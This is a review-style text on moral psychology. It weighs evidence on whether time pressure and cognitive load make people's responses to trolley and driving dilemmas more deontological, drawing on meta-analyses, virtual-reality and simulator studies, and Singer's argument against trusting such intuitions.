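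Experiments on time pressure test the model more directly. If utilitarian responses depend on controlled thinking, people who are rushed or whose working memory is occupied should give fewer of them and more deontological ones, especially in personal dilemmas, where there is a strong emotion to override. The model still allows for some quick utilitarian responses. As *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* points out, a person may accept a sacrifice because they control their emotions well or because they feel little emotion to begin with. Someone who feels almost nothing about pushing the man could approve of it quickly.

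### Cushman's alternative

The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a different division in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). He thought it was misleading to contrast emotion with reasoning, because a person who counts deaths must also care about them. In his account, one system values actions by habit, based on how similar actions turned out before, and another predicts each action's outcomes and values those. He took this distinction from research on reinforcement learning, which studies how people, animals and computer programs learn from reward and punishment.

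A simple rule describes how an action gains its habitual value:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the learner learns. Suppose pushing other children starts with a value of 0 for a child, each push brings a telling-off worth −1, and α is 0.2. The value of pushing is −0.20 after one telling-off, −0.36 after two and about −0.89 after ten. By then the child dislikes pushing people without having to think about what will happen next.

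The outcome-based value of an action is calculated like expected harm, but includes good results as well as bad ones. In Footbridge, if a death counts as −1, pushing the man scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so this system favours pushing. Habit counts against pushing, because pushing people has nearly always turned out badly. Most people have no such history with railway levers, which would explain why Switch is easier.

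The two values can diverge because habits are slow to change. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing it after the food is no longer worth having. Cushman and his colleagues looked for something similar in people in an experiment published in 2012. Participants carried out pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. Their blood vessels constricted more than those of people who watched the same acts or made similar movements that did not resemble violence. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, so expected harm can't explain the reaction.

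Cushman's account makes a less definite prediction about haste. Retrieving a learned value should be quicker than predicting outcomes, so people in a hurry should rely more on habit. But a typical dilemma states the outcomes, and comparing five deaths with one takes very little time. Habits also need not be deontological, since someone who has worked for years in disaster medicine might have learned to help the larger group automatically.

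### What response times show

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, tested the dual-process model on 82 students. The dilemmas included Footbridge and a case in which a parent must smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding, including the baby. Participants answered some dilemmas while searching for a digit on the screen. Psychologists call such a task cognitive load because it uses up working memory.

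People gave about as many utilitarian responses under cognitive load as without it, although the most obvious prediction was that they would give fewer. But load slowed those responses by 0.75 seconds on average and did not affect the speed of deontological ones. Greene and colleagues took this as evidence that utilitarian responses need controlled thinking. A later replication with 85 people did not find a clear slowdown.

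Response times had been part of the evidence for the dual-process model since 2001, when participants took longer to approve of the harm in personal dilemmas than to reject it. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the difference came mainly from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harm. Greene replied that his critics had confused the model with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, which was independent of it.

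Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay thought that utilitarian and deontological considerations both come to mind early and compete. This would explain slow utilitarian responses without assuming that people first have a deontological impulse and then override it. Some people lean more towards saving the larger number, and some dilemmas pull more strongly against it, so people answer slowly when the two are closely balanced. Suppose 20 people in 100 approve of pushing the man. Many of those 20 are probably close to undecided, since the case pulls strongly the other way, while many of the 80 who refuse never had any doubt. The average approval will then be slower than the average refusal. In a dilemma where 80% approve, the refusals will be slower.

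Dilemmas in which a utilitarian and a deontological response are equally likely can separate this explanation from Greene's model. If people must override a first impulse to give a utilitarian response, it should still be slower in these cases. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that Baron and his co-workers found no difference in response time. Baron and Gürçay then analysed 26 experiments together and concluded that response time does not reliably predict which answer a person gives. So a slow answer shows that someone found the choice difficult, but not that they began with a different answer.

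### Answering against the clock

Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig tested the effect of time pressure in 2011 by having 67 students respond to moral dilemmas either within 8 seconds or only after 3 minutes. The hurried group gave more deontological responses in personal dilemmas that divided opinion, but not in impersonal ones, as Greene's model predicts. A second experiment, with 80 students, replaced the time limits with instructions to answer quickly or to deliberate carefully, and produced the same pattern. Denise and Robert Cummins also found fewer utilitarian responses when they restricted people's time.

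Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. They randomly assigned 543 people to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds and the other 559 to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. Everyone judged whether the sacrifice was morally right in four dilemmas: Switch, Footbridge, one in which a hospital watchman can redirect deadly fumes from three patients to one, and one in which passengers can keep an overcrowded lifeboat afloat by throwing an injured person overboard.

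| Dilemma | Utilitarian responses within 35 seconds | After a 35-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Hospital fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10) and was in the opposite direction from the one Greene's model predicts. The differences for Switch and Footbridge were significant, but also opposite to the prediction. Only the lifeboat dilemma showed a difference in the predicted direction, which became significant when the researchers adjusted for age, gender and country. In a separate experiment, Tinghög and colleagues gave 311 Swedish students a demanding or an easier version of an attention or memory task. The students gave utilitarian responses 46.0% of the time with the demanding version and 50.7% with the easier one, but this difference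 was not significant either.

The 35-second limit included reading time. The Footbridge text is about 120 words long, which takes 30 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so some people may have answered before they fully understood the case. Guessing would push the results towards 50%, which could explain why approval in Footbridge rose from 15% to 25%. But guessing would have lowered approval in Switch, and approval there rose too. The researchers used a puzzle about jellybeans to check that time pressure makes people more intuitive, and it did, but the puzzle had a limit of 7 seconds. This is reasonable evidence that short limits have that effect, but weaker evidence that the 35-second limit did.

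Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo argued in 2020 that haste can reveal utilitarian intuitions. In four online experiments with 2,264 people, they told some participants to think fast and gave them very little time, while others had to wait and think carefully. All the dilemmas were personal, and so should have been the most likely to support Greene's model. But Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo concluded that people can reach utilitarian answers even under extreme time pressure.

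*Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024), a small Italian study, tested whether impulsive people respond differently to time pressure. Participants read each scenario at their own pace and then saw the proposed sacrifice. Twenty-five students had 8 seconds to read the proposal and answer, and 28 had no time limit. The hurried group took less than 6 seconds on average and the other group took 9 to 10, but their choices were almost identical. The hurried group accepted 71% of sacrifices in cases like Switch, compared with 68% in the other group, and both groups accepted 22% in cases like Footbridge.

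Impulsivity did not change which option people chose, although students who reported racing thoughts took longer to choose when there was no time limit. Students who scored higher on responsiveness to rewards accepted more sacrifices with or without the limit. With only 53 participants, Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues could have missed a modest effect of time pressure, so their result is only weak evidence that time pressure has no effect.

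All of these limits are long compared with the time available before a crash. Eight seconds is about seven times as long as the car in the 50 km/h case takes to reach the five people, and a driver also has to see and understand the danger in that shorter time.

### Quick awareness of consequences

Greene's model could be wrong about speed even if people do have two ways of thinking. If the two work in sequence, someone who immediately refuses a sacrifice has not yet considered how many lives it would save. If they start together, the person may notice the conflict but not finish the calculation. It is also possible that both the harm and the number of lives saved come to mind intuitively.

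*Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) compared these possibilities by reversing some of the dilemmas. In the reversed version of Switch, pulling the lever kills five people and saves one, so pulling it is wrong under both theories. If people who refuse in the normal version haven't considered the numbers, they should feel equally sure of both refusals. Participants also had to memorise a pattern of dots while deciding. Half of them had a difficult pattern, which should have left little working memory for deliberation.

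In the first experiment, 191 people remembered the dots well enough to be included. They were willing to make the sacrifice in 80% of the normal cases and about 12% of the reversed ones. People who refused in the normal version were 0.66 points less confident, on a seven-point scale, than when they refused in the reversed version. The difficult pattern did not noticeably reduce this difference. Białek and De Neys concluded that even people who refuse are intuitively aware of the lives they could save. The main weakness is that this comparison involved only about 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of memory load. But a second experiment produced nearly the same loss of confidence.

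The difficult pattern made participants less willing to sacrifice someone when Białek and De Neys asked "would you" do it, in the first experiment, but had no such effect when they asked whether the sacrifice was morally acceptable, in the second. Haste or distraction may therefore affect what people say they would do more than what they think is right.

In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bence Bago and De Neys asked people to answer each dilemma twice, first under a deadline while remembering a dot pattern, and then with time to reconsider. Most people whose final response was utilitarian had already given that response the first time. If people needed to deliberate to override an initial non-utilitarian response, many more of them should have changed their answers.

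This does not require fast arithmetic, since anyone can see at once that five is more than one. Comparing a 20% risk to one person with a 5% risk to each of five would be much harder, and these experiments do not show that people can do it intuitively.

### Two meta-analyses

Individual experiments disagree partly because most are small. If hurrying changes moral judgement by about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary between people), a researcher needs more than 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Few experiments have close to that many. A meta-analysis can help by combining many results, but the flaws in those experiments carry over into it.

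A 2024 meta-analysis covers 68 studies in 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The studies used time limits, memory tasks, fatigue or stress, and prompts to think carefully or quickly. The average effect was g = 0.06, where g is the difference between the groups in standard deviations and a positive number supports Greene's model. The 95% confidence interval was 0.00 to 0.12, and p was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

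*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), by Alina Fahrenwaldt, Susann Fiedler, Jerome Olsen and Rima-Maria Rahal, combines 731 effects from 139 studies. The odds of a deontological response were about 18% higher when people thought intuitively (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). Rahal called the answer to the title's question "complicated" when announcing the results (rmrahal, 2025).

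The two results are on different scales, but there is a standard approximation for converting an odds ratio to a standardised difference, d:

d = ln(1.18) × √3 / π ≈ 0.166 × 0.551 ≈ 0.09

An odds ratio of 1.18 would raise deontological responses from 50% to about 54%, because 1.18 / (1 + 1.18) ≈ 0.54. The same conversion in reverse gives a rise from 50% to about 53% for the 2024 result.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *Intuitive deontology?* |
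|---|---|---|
| Studies | 68 | 139 |
| Reported effect | g = 0.06 | Odds ratio 1.18 |
| Standardised difference (95% interval) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) | About 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| Deontological responses, starting from 50% | About 53% | About 54% |
| Clearly different from zero? | Not quite | Yes |

The analyses estimate effects of roughly the same size, though some similarity is expected because they must share many experiments. They differ on whether the effect is distinguishable from zero. The 2025 analysis has more data and so a narrower interval, but more data cannot remove a bias in which results researchers publish.

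The 2024 analysis found signs of such a bias. Small studies vary a lot by chance, so some should find effects in the wrong direction, but hardly any of the published ones did. One standard correction estimates how many results are missing and fills them in. It added 17, which changed the average effect to −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. A different correction gave −0.11, which would mean careful thought makes people less utilitarian, but this method tends to overcorrect.

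*Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Houston, 2010), a Harvard master's thesis, reports four online experiments that failed to find the predicted interference. Null results like these rarely reach a journal. The 2024 analysis includes the thesis, but there may be others that nobody wrote up.

Small studies could also find larger effects for a legitimate reason, for instance if researchers can control a small laboratory experiment better than an online survey. The average effect was 0.11 in studies that successfully checked whether participants were thinking more intuitively or more carefully, and 0.15 in studies of students. Both were statistically significant, but the 2024 analysis compared many subgroups, and some were likely to stand out by chance. Personal dilemmas, where Greene's model predicts the largest effect,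 had an average effect of only 0.03.

The headline figures combine time pressure with other methods, so neither estimates the effect of a deadline alone. In the 2024 analysis, 33 effects came from time limits alone, and their average was not clearly different from zero. Studies that combined several methods, including the four by Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo, had an average of −0.09, slightly against the model. The analysis excluded experiments that asked people what they would do rather than what is right, and Białek and De Neys's first experiment suggests that the effect might be larger in such experiments.

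Hurrying probably has little or no effect on moral judgement in these dilemmas. A shift of three or four percentage points is much smaller than the difference between dilemmas. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, approval of the sacrifice was more than 40 points higher in Switch than in Footbridge, whether people hurried or waited.

### What a refusal can mean

Even a reliable increase in deontological responses would not show that hurried people care more about duties. In most sacrificial dilemmas, the deontological response is to do nothing. A person might give it because they think killing is wrong, or because they dislike taking responsibility, cannot decide, or did not understand the question.

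Quinlan and Cohen argue that labelling choices as utilitarian or deontological depends on three assumptions: that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes in applying it. If half the participants pull the lever, researchers may conclude that half are thinking as utilitarians. But the result would be the same if everyone tossed a coin, or if everyone tried to save the most lives and got it wrong half the time, though such frequent mistakes are hard to believe when the choice is between one death and five.

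In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, one more utilitarian response means one fewer deontological response, so researchers can't tell whether a person cares a lot about both lives and duties or very little about either. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed this problem by adding cases in which the harmful act would make the outcome worse, like the reversed Switch. They used process dissociation to estimate two tendencies separately. U is the probability that concern for outcomes settles the answer, and D is the probability that opposition to harm settles it when concern for outcomes has not.

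A person rejects the harmful act in a reversed case if either tendency settles the answer, but in an ordinary dilemma only if D does:

rejection in reversed cases = U + (1 − U) × D

rejection in ordinary dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

U is the rejection rate in the reversed cases minus the rate in ordinary dilemmas, and D is the rate in ordinary dilemmas divided by 1 − U. Suppose Anna and Ben both reject 40% of sacrifices in ordinary dilemmas, but in the reversed cases Anna rejects the harmful act 90% of the time and Ben 50%. Anna's U is then 0.50 and her D is 0.80, while Ben's are 0.10 and about 0.44. In an ordinary experiment, they would appear equally utilitarian, although Anna is much more concerned about both outcomes and harm.

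People like Anna do exist. In five studies and a meta-analysis with 1,218 participants, Bostyn et al. (2021) found that people who were sensitive to moral principles, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, scored higher on both tendencies.

Process dissociation also allows a more precise test of Greene's model, since lack of time or working memory should lower U and leave D unchanged. In an experiment with fewer than 60 participants, Conway and Gawronski found a lower U when people had to memorise a string of characters. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* cites this result as support for the model. But the 2024 meta-analysis combined 12 such studies, with 2,577 participants, and found an average effect on U of only 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23. This is compatible with either a small effect in the predicted direction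 or no effect.

Process dissociation still cannot distinguish a person who objects to harm from one who prefers not to act, because both refuse in both kinds of case. Gawronski and his colleagues therefore introduced the CNI model in 2017, which measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). It requires some dilemmas in which a norm forbids acting, for instance because the act would kill a patient, and others in which a norm calls for action, such as stopping somebody else from killing one. In each kind, acting sometimes produces the better outcome and sometimes the worse one. A person who follows norms will act when a norm calls for it, whereas one who prefers inaction will tend to refuse in every case.

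When a norm forbids the act but its benefits exceed its costs, the model gives

probability of acting = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

With C at 0.30, N at 0.50 and I at 0.60, a person acts 44% of the time. If time pressure raised I, the general preference for inaction, to 0.80 and changed nothing else, the person would act 37% of the time. An ordinary experiment would show deontological responses rising from 56% to 63%, although the person cared no more about norms and no less about consequences.

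Something like this may have happened in two experiments on cognitive load, in which Gawronski and his colleagues gave people a memory task. The task increased people's preference for inaction but did not clearly change their sensitivity to consequences or norms. Greene's model would have predicted a fall in sensitivity to consequences. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes another result that is hard to explain with Greene's model. People who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to norms, but no more sensitive to consequences.

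Quinlan and Cohen think neither process dissociation nor the CNI model solves the problem of labels. Researchers using either method still decide in advance which answer counts as utilitarian, and they treat a mistake as a lack of concern. Someone who wants to save the most lives but misreads the numbers under time pressure will get a lower score on concern for outcomes. This matters most when the deadline is very short, because people are then most likely to misunderstand the case.

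## What people do with a second or two at the wheel

A driver who had eight seconds to decide, as participants in some laboratory experiments do, could brake to a stop and would not face a dilemma. A car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time, and a driver who takes a full second to react can stop it in about 26 metres.

Laboratory time limits are long because people have to read the dilemma. Some researchers have instead put people in virtual cars, where the time limit starts when the obstacles come into view.

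### Four seconds or one

In the 2017 experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues, 105 people, mostly university students and visitors to a philosophy conference, wore virtual-reality headsets that put them in the driver's seat of a car. On each drive, obstacles emerged from fog, usually one in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. Participants chose a lane with the arrow keys and could not brake. The 17 possible obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Everyone made nine choices with 4 seconds to decide and nine with 1 second, which is close to the 1.1 seconds of the 50 km/h case.

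Hardly anyone would deliberately hit an obstacle with a free lane next to it, so the trials with an empty lane show how often people failed to steer where they wanted. Participants hit the obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds and 12.0% when they had one. Each person met an empty lane about once at each time limit, so these rates represent roughly 3 and 12 wrong choices in total. Pressing keys at random would have produced a rate of 50%, so most people could still steer where they wanted in one second, at least when they knew a choice was coming.

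Sütfeld and colleagues then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options, to give each obstacle a number that they called its value of life. If a and b are the values of two obstacles, then, leaving aside any preference for a particular lane,

probability of sparing the first = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. With four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the formula gives a 65.5% chance that a driver would spare the boy. Two obstacles with equal values have a 50% chance each, and a difference of 3 gives the more valued one a 95% chance.

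Only the differences between values are meaningful, because adding 10 to every value would leave the predictions unchanged. The boy's life is therefore not "worth" 1.3 times the man's. The values also don't show how strongly anyone feels. If half the participants always spared the boy and the other half always spared the man, the two would have equal values, just as if everyone had tossed a coin.

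This single scale correctly predicted 91.6% of choices when people had four seconds and 80.8% when they had one. A more complicated model, with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, did slightly worse because it also fitted chance patterns. A much simpler model, with only five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups), predicted 91.2% of the four-second choices. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from people running over objects to spare animals and animals to spare people, which utilitarians and intuitionists would both expect. Sütfeld and colleagues also left out three participants whose choices contradicted the model in more than half of their trials, which makes the model look a little more accurate than it was.

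When people had only one second, the range of values halved. If the difference between the boy and the man shrank in proportion, the chance of sparing the boy would fall from 65.5% to 58%. The narrower range might mean that hurried people care less about whom they hit, or only that they more often hit the one they meant to spare. The researchers could not tell which. A rough calculation suggests that mistakes explain most of the change. If people made mistakes in every kind of trial as often as they did with an empty lane, the extra mistakes alone would lower the model's accuracy from 91.6% to about 84%, roughly three-quarters of the actual drop.

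When people had four seconds to decide, they were slightly reluctant to change lanes. The effect corresponds to about a 62% chance of staying in lane when both obstacles are in the same category. With one second, this reluctance disappeared, and participants changed lanes more often overall. If staying in lane counts as a deontological response, extra time made people more deontological, the opposite of what Greene's dual-process model predicts. But that label is doubtful, because the driver is steering the car and will hit something in either lane.

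### Headsets and text

Virtual reality takes a lot of work to build, so a much cheaper written survey would be preferable if it gave the same answers. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues compared the two in a pair of studies in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019). In one, 85 people chose either in a headset, with just over four seconds per choice, or at an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some dilemmas as a realistic road and others as text.

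The method made little difference. Across both studies, participants spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and old people about 10%. The headset group had about four seconds to answer. At least 72% of the answers given without a time limit also came within that time, so a four-second limit is not very restrictive when there are only two obstacles to compare.

In the other study, 93 people sometimes had only 1.2 seconds to decide, or 1.6 seconds when the choice was presented as text. Under this time pressure, their preference for sparing the young over the old became weaker, but they were no more likely to stay in their lane. As in 2017, Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether people had stopped weighing the victims' ages or had mistaken one kind of person for another. In their review, Pucci and Gagliardi describe this result as time pressure reducing utilitarianism.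 That is misleading, because each lane contained at most one person, so no choice between people could save more lives, and the result is about utilitarianism only if utilitarians count years of life.

### Two seconds in a driving simulator

Participants in these virtual-reality experiments knew they would have to choose. By contrast, Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel*, surprised 32 drivers in a simulator built around a real car. They were driving at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in fog when five pedestrians appeared on a crossing two seconds ahead. For half of the drivers, a single pedestrian was also entering the crossing from the left, while for the rest the left side was clear.

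In the group with the single pedestrian, 7 of the 16 drivers steered left and hit one person instead of five. In the other group, 10 of the 16 steered left and hit nobody. The remaining six hit five people when they could have missed everyone, which isn't the right choice under any moral theory.

These six drivers make it hard to interpret the first group. If only 10 drivers in 16 can steer out of the way in time, the 7 who steered towards the single pedestrian are 70% of those who could have done so. That is closer to the 89% who chose to save the larger group in an earlier virtual trolley experiment, which Samuel and colleagues used as their benchmark. The estimate is very rough because the two groups differ by only three drivers, which could easily be chance.

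Drivers typically take about 1.5 seconds to perceive a hazard and begin to respond. That leaves half a second, or 10 metres at 45 mph, in which to steer. Samuel and colleagues suggest that stress also made the drivers fixate on the five pedestrians instead of looking for a way out. Their eye-tracking data support this only weakly, because glances to the left, where the way out was, did not become measurably less frequent. Some of the failures may have a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers had told everyone to stay in the right-hand lane.

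People do much better when they are watching for an obstacle. Kaul and Yamani, in *Ethics or Self-Preservation?*, asked people online to monitor a simulated automated car and intervene if it ought to change lanes. With five bollards ahead, participants intervened about 96% of the time, whether the next lane was empty or had one bollard in it. Similarly, *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* reports virtual-reality experiments in which drivers had about four seconds to choose and mostly tried to cause as little harm as possible.

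### Drivers who never noticed a choice

*Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, 2019) reports another small experiment, which compared what drivers did with what they later thought was right. Sixteen people drove an uneventful route for about ten minutes. Then a lorry pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and headed straight for them, and their brakes failed. They could swerve right into a barrier or barrels, swerve left into the bus, or hit the lorry. Nine swerved left, three swerved right and four did not swerve.

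Afterwards, the drivers watched a video of the emergency and chose the response they considered most ethical. Eleven picked one that would have spared the bus, but only seven had spared it when driving. Six drivers had hit the bus and then said it was better to avoid it, while two had done the reverse. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

None of the drivers described the crash as an ethical choice. They said that it was sudden and that the lorry had swerved towards them. Pradhan and colleagues were not sure that every driver had noticed the bus, and any who hadn't could not have been weighing its passengers' lives.

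Steering habits may explain some of the choices. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, gave 31 American students a similar emergency six times. In half the trials the lorry pulled out from behind the bus. In the other half the bus pulled out from behind the lorry, so the driver had to turn left to spare the bus. Participants made the choice the researchers called utilitarian 80% of the time in the first arrangement and 40% in the second. They swerved right about twice as often as left, probably because Americans drive on the right and the danger was ahead and to the left. A researcher who used only one arrangement could have mistaken this habit for a moral preference.

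Wang and colleagues also varied how long the two vehicles were in view before impact, but one of the vehicles always pulled out with two seconds left. Participants made utilitarian choices 44% of the time with 4 seconds, 74% with 5 and 61% with 7. Having longer to look at the road may have raised the rate, but it is odd that the rate was lower with 7 seconds than with 5. Everyone met the emergencies in the same order, so practice could also have affected the results.

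### The passenger, the pedestrian and the clock

Surveys about automated cars can include many more people than simulator studies. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which people looked at pictures of a car that would kill either its passengers or pedestrians. The last was a laboratory experiment with 128 people in Denmark. They had either less than 5 seconds or up to 60 seconds for each dilemma, and answered as an observer, as the passenger and as the pedestrian. The table shows how often they sacrificed the pedestrians.

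| Perspective | Less than 5 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

People who had to decide quickly were more protective of pedestrians, whichever perspective they imagined. But perspective had a larger effect than time pressure. Among people given up to 60 seconds to decide, imagining themselves as the passenger instead of the pedestrian raised the share who sacrificed pedestrians by 15 percentage points.

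Overall, time pressure lowered the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 35%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the regression appears to treat the 10,752 answers as independent when they came from 128 people who each answered 84 times. Other features of the dilemmas had much larger effects. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were 79% lower when there were four of them rather than one, and 3.6 times as high when they were crossing on a red light.

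The effect of time looked bigger in the online studies. In the first, with one passenger and one pedestrian, hurried participants sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, and unhurried participants did so 36.5% of the time. But the software did not enforce the time limits, so Frank and colleagues removed slow answers from the hurried group and quick answers from the other, which excluded almost a quarter of the 807 participants. People who naturally answer quickly therefore remained only in the hurried group, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of people in each group rather than the time they had. The Danish experiment avoided this problem by repeating a dilemma until the participant answered within the limit.

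One of the online studies also tested whether the passenger's seat mattered. The car drove itself, so the passenger had no control, but people were more willing to sacrifice a passenger in the front left seat than one in the back, perhaps because someone in the usual driver's seat looks responsible for the car.

Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, gave 406 people eight illustrated dilemmas in which swerving would spare the pedestrians but endanger the passengers. Participants had either 15 seconds to answer or no limit. By the paper's reported counts, 64.4% of answers favoured swerving with the limit and 60.8% without it. The researchers concluded that time pressure makes people more likely to swerve (p = 0.047), but the evidence is fragile. The timed group missed the deadline in 90 cases, nearly 6% of its total, and the difference disappears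 if none of those answers would have been to swerve. The limit was also mild, only half a second below the average time people had needed in a pretest.

The survey offered "no preference" as a third option, and participants chose it 18.9% of the time. Most traffic experiments force people to pick a victim, so they cannot record the indifference that a utilitarian would feel between one passenger and one pedestrian at equal risk. But participants in this survey chose "no preference" only slightly more often when the numbers were equal (about 21%) than when they were not (17%).

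A pre-registered project, whose researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, tested a longer delay. *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models* (Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 185 people who imagined being the passenger in an automated car. In each of three written dilemmas, the car would kill either them or three pedestrians. After reading, one group had at most 7 seconds to decide, another had to wait at least 60 seconds, and a third could take as long as they liked.

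The hurried group chose to sacrifice themselves 65% of the time on average, compared with 55% for those who had to wait and 59% for those without a limit. These differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment does not rule out that time pressure nearly halved the odds of self-sacrifice, or multiplied them by five, compared with having no limit. Dalla Bona and colleagues had no funding and planned for only a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected. Their Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect of time by a factor of 3.6, which is modest evidence.

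In all three sets of results, people in a hurry were somewhat more willing to endanger the passenger, but the researchers classified this choice differently. Frank and colleagues call it deontological because it avoids harming an innocent pedestrian. Dalla Bona and colleagues call it utilitarian because there were three pedestrians and one passenger. A quick tendency to protect pedestrians would explain both results, whatever moral theory people hold. That tendency would also suit an intuitionist who thinks passengers should bear the danger of their own journey, though the evidence that haste strengthens the tendency is weak.

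### Saying and doing

People also do things in virtual reality that they do not approve of on paper. The review by Pucci and Gagliardi covers 29 papers, several of which compare actions in virtual reality with judgments on paper for Footbridge or Switch. The first experiment in the table found a gap of 50 percentage points, and later ones mostly found smaller gaps.

| Dilemma | Participants | Made the sacrifice in virtual reality | Accepted it in a questionnaire or text |
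|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| Footbridge | 82 | 53% | 18% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |
| Switch | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Switch | 60 | 82% | 77% |

The gap between headset and questionnaire results always has the same direction, but in Footbridge it ranges from 12 to 53 percentage points. One explanation is that people in a headset can see the five who are about to die, so they pay more attention to the outcome. Another is that many of the questionnaires asked what was morally acceptable, while the headset studies recorded what people did. Someone may push the man and still believe it is wrong. Pushing a virtual man is also easier than pushing a real one.

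Sütfeld and colleagues presented traffic dilemmas both in a headset and as text, and people made nearly the same choices about which victim to spare. This partly supports the second explanation. But a traffic dilemma also involves nothing as unpleasant as pushing a man off a bridge, which could be why the headset made less difference.

The gap between what people do and what they approve of can also go the other way. In the school-bus emergency, fewer drivers spared the bus than later said it was right to do so, whereas in Footbridge more people made the sacrifice than approved of it. Engineers therefore could not predict drivers' behaviour by applying a standard correction to survey answers.

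### Brakes that do not work

Researchers usually disable the brakes in these experiments, or make the car too fast for braking to help, because otherwise participants would brake and there would be no choice to study. In the school-bus emergency, 14 of the 16 drivers pressed the brake pedal even though it did nothing. Braking seems to be what most drivers do first, and in the 50 km/h case it is also what an intuitionist would choose over driving onto the pavement. These experiments cannot show how many drivers would make the same choice, because they leave out the option of braking in lane to protect someone on the pavement.

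Virtual-reality experiments also leave out real danger to the driver. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, 70% of the 189 people in one experiment were willing to sacrifice themselves to save five to seven pedestrians. In another, with 15 people, nobody sacrificed themselves. The experiments differed in other ways, and 15 people is a very small sample. Because nobody risked being hurt in either experiment, even the larger one is poor evidence of how many drivers would steer into a real wall.

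## Whether quick intuitions should guide a machine

Many philosophers test moral theories against people's reactions to particular cases. Most people refuse to push the man in Footbridge, which seems to count against any theory that requires pushing him. If this method is sound, engineers should take seriously the feeling that a car must not turn towards a bystander. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene think psychology has undermined the method, at least for reactions of this kind.

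### The argument against trusting refusals

Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) suggested that common moral intuitions may be a biological residue of human evolution, and that if so, it is unclear why they should have any authority. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, for instance by hitting or pushing. Singer thought people had evolved a strong emotional reaction against this kind of violence but not against pulling a lever, which became a way to kill only recently. He saw no moral importance in whether a method of killing became possible a million years ago or two hundred years ago.

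The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People refuse to push the man because of an automatic emotional reaction.
2. This reaction depends on features such as whether the killer uses physical force on the victim.
3. Such features make no moral difference.
4. So the refusals are poor evidence that pushing the man is wrong.

Greene and five co-workers published the best evidence for the second premise in 2009. Only 31% of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, but 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track. 33% approved of pushing him with a pole, so muscular force seems to matter more than touch. The man's body stops the trolley in all three versions, so the doctrine of double effect would forbid them all.

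Suppose someone thinks pushing the man is equally likely to be wrong or permissible. If people reject 90% of wrong acts and 30% of permissible ones, their refusal to push raises the probability that pushing is wrong to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. But if they reject 80% of permissible acts that involve shoving someone, and still 90% of wrong ones, the probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%. In that case their refusal provides almost no evidence that pushing is wrong, though this does not show that pushing is right.

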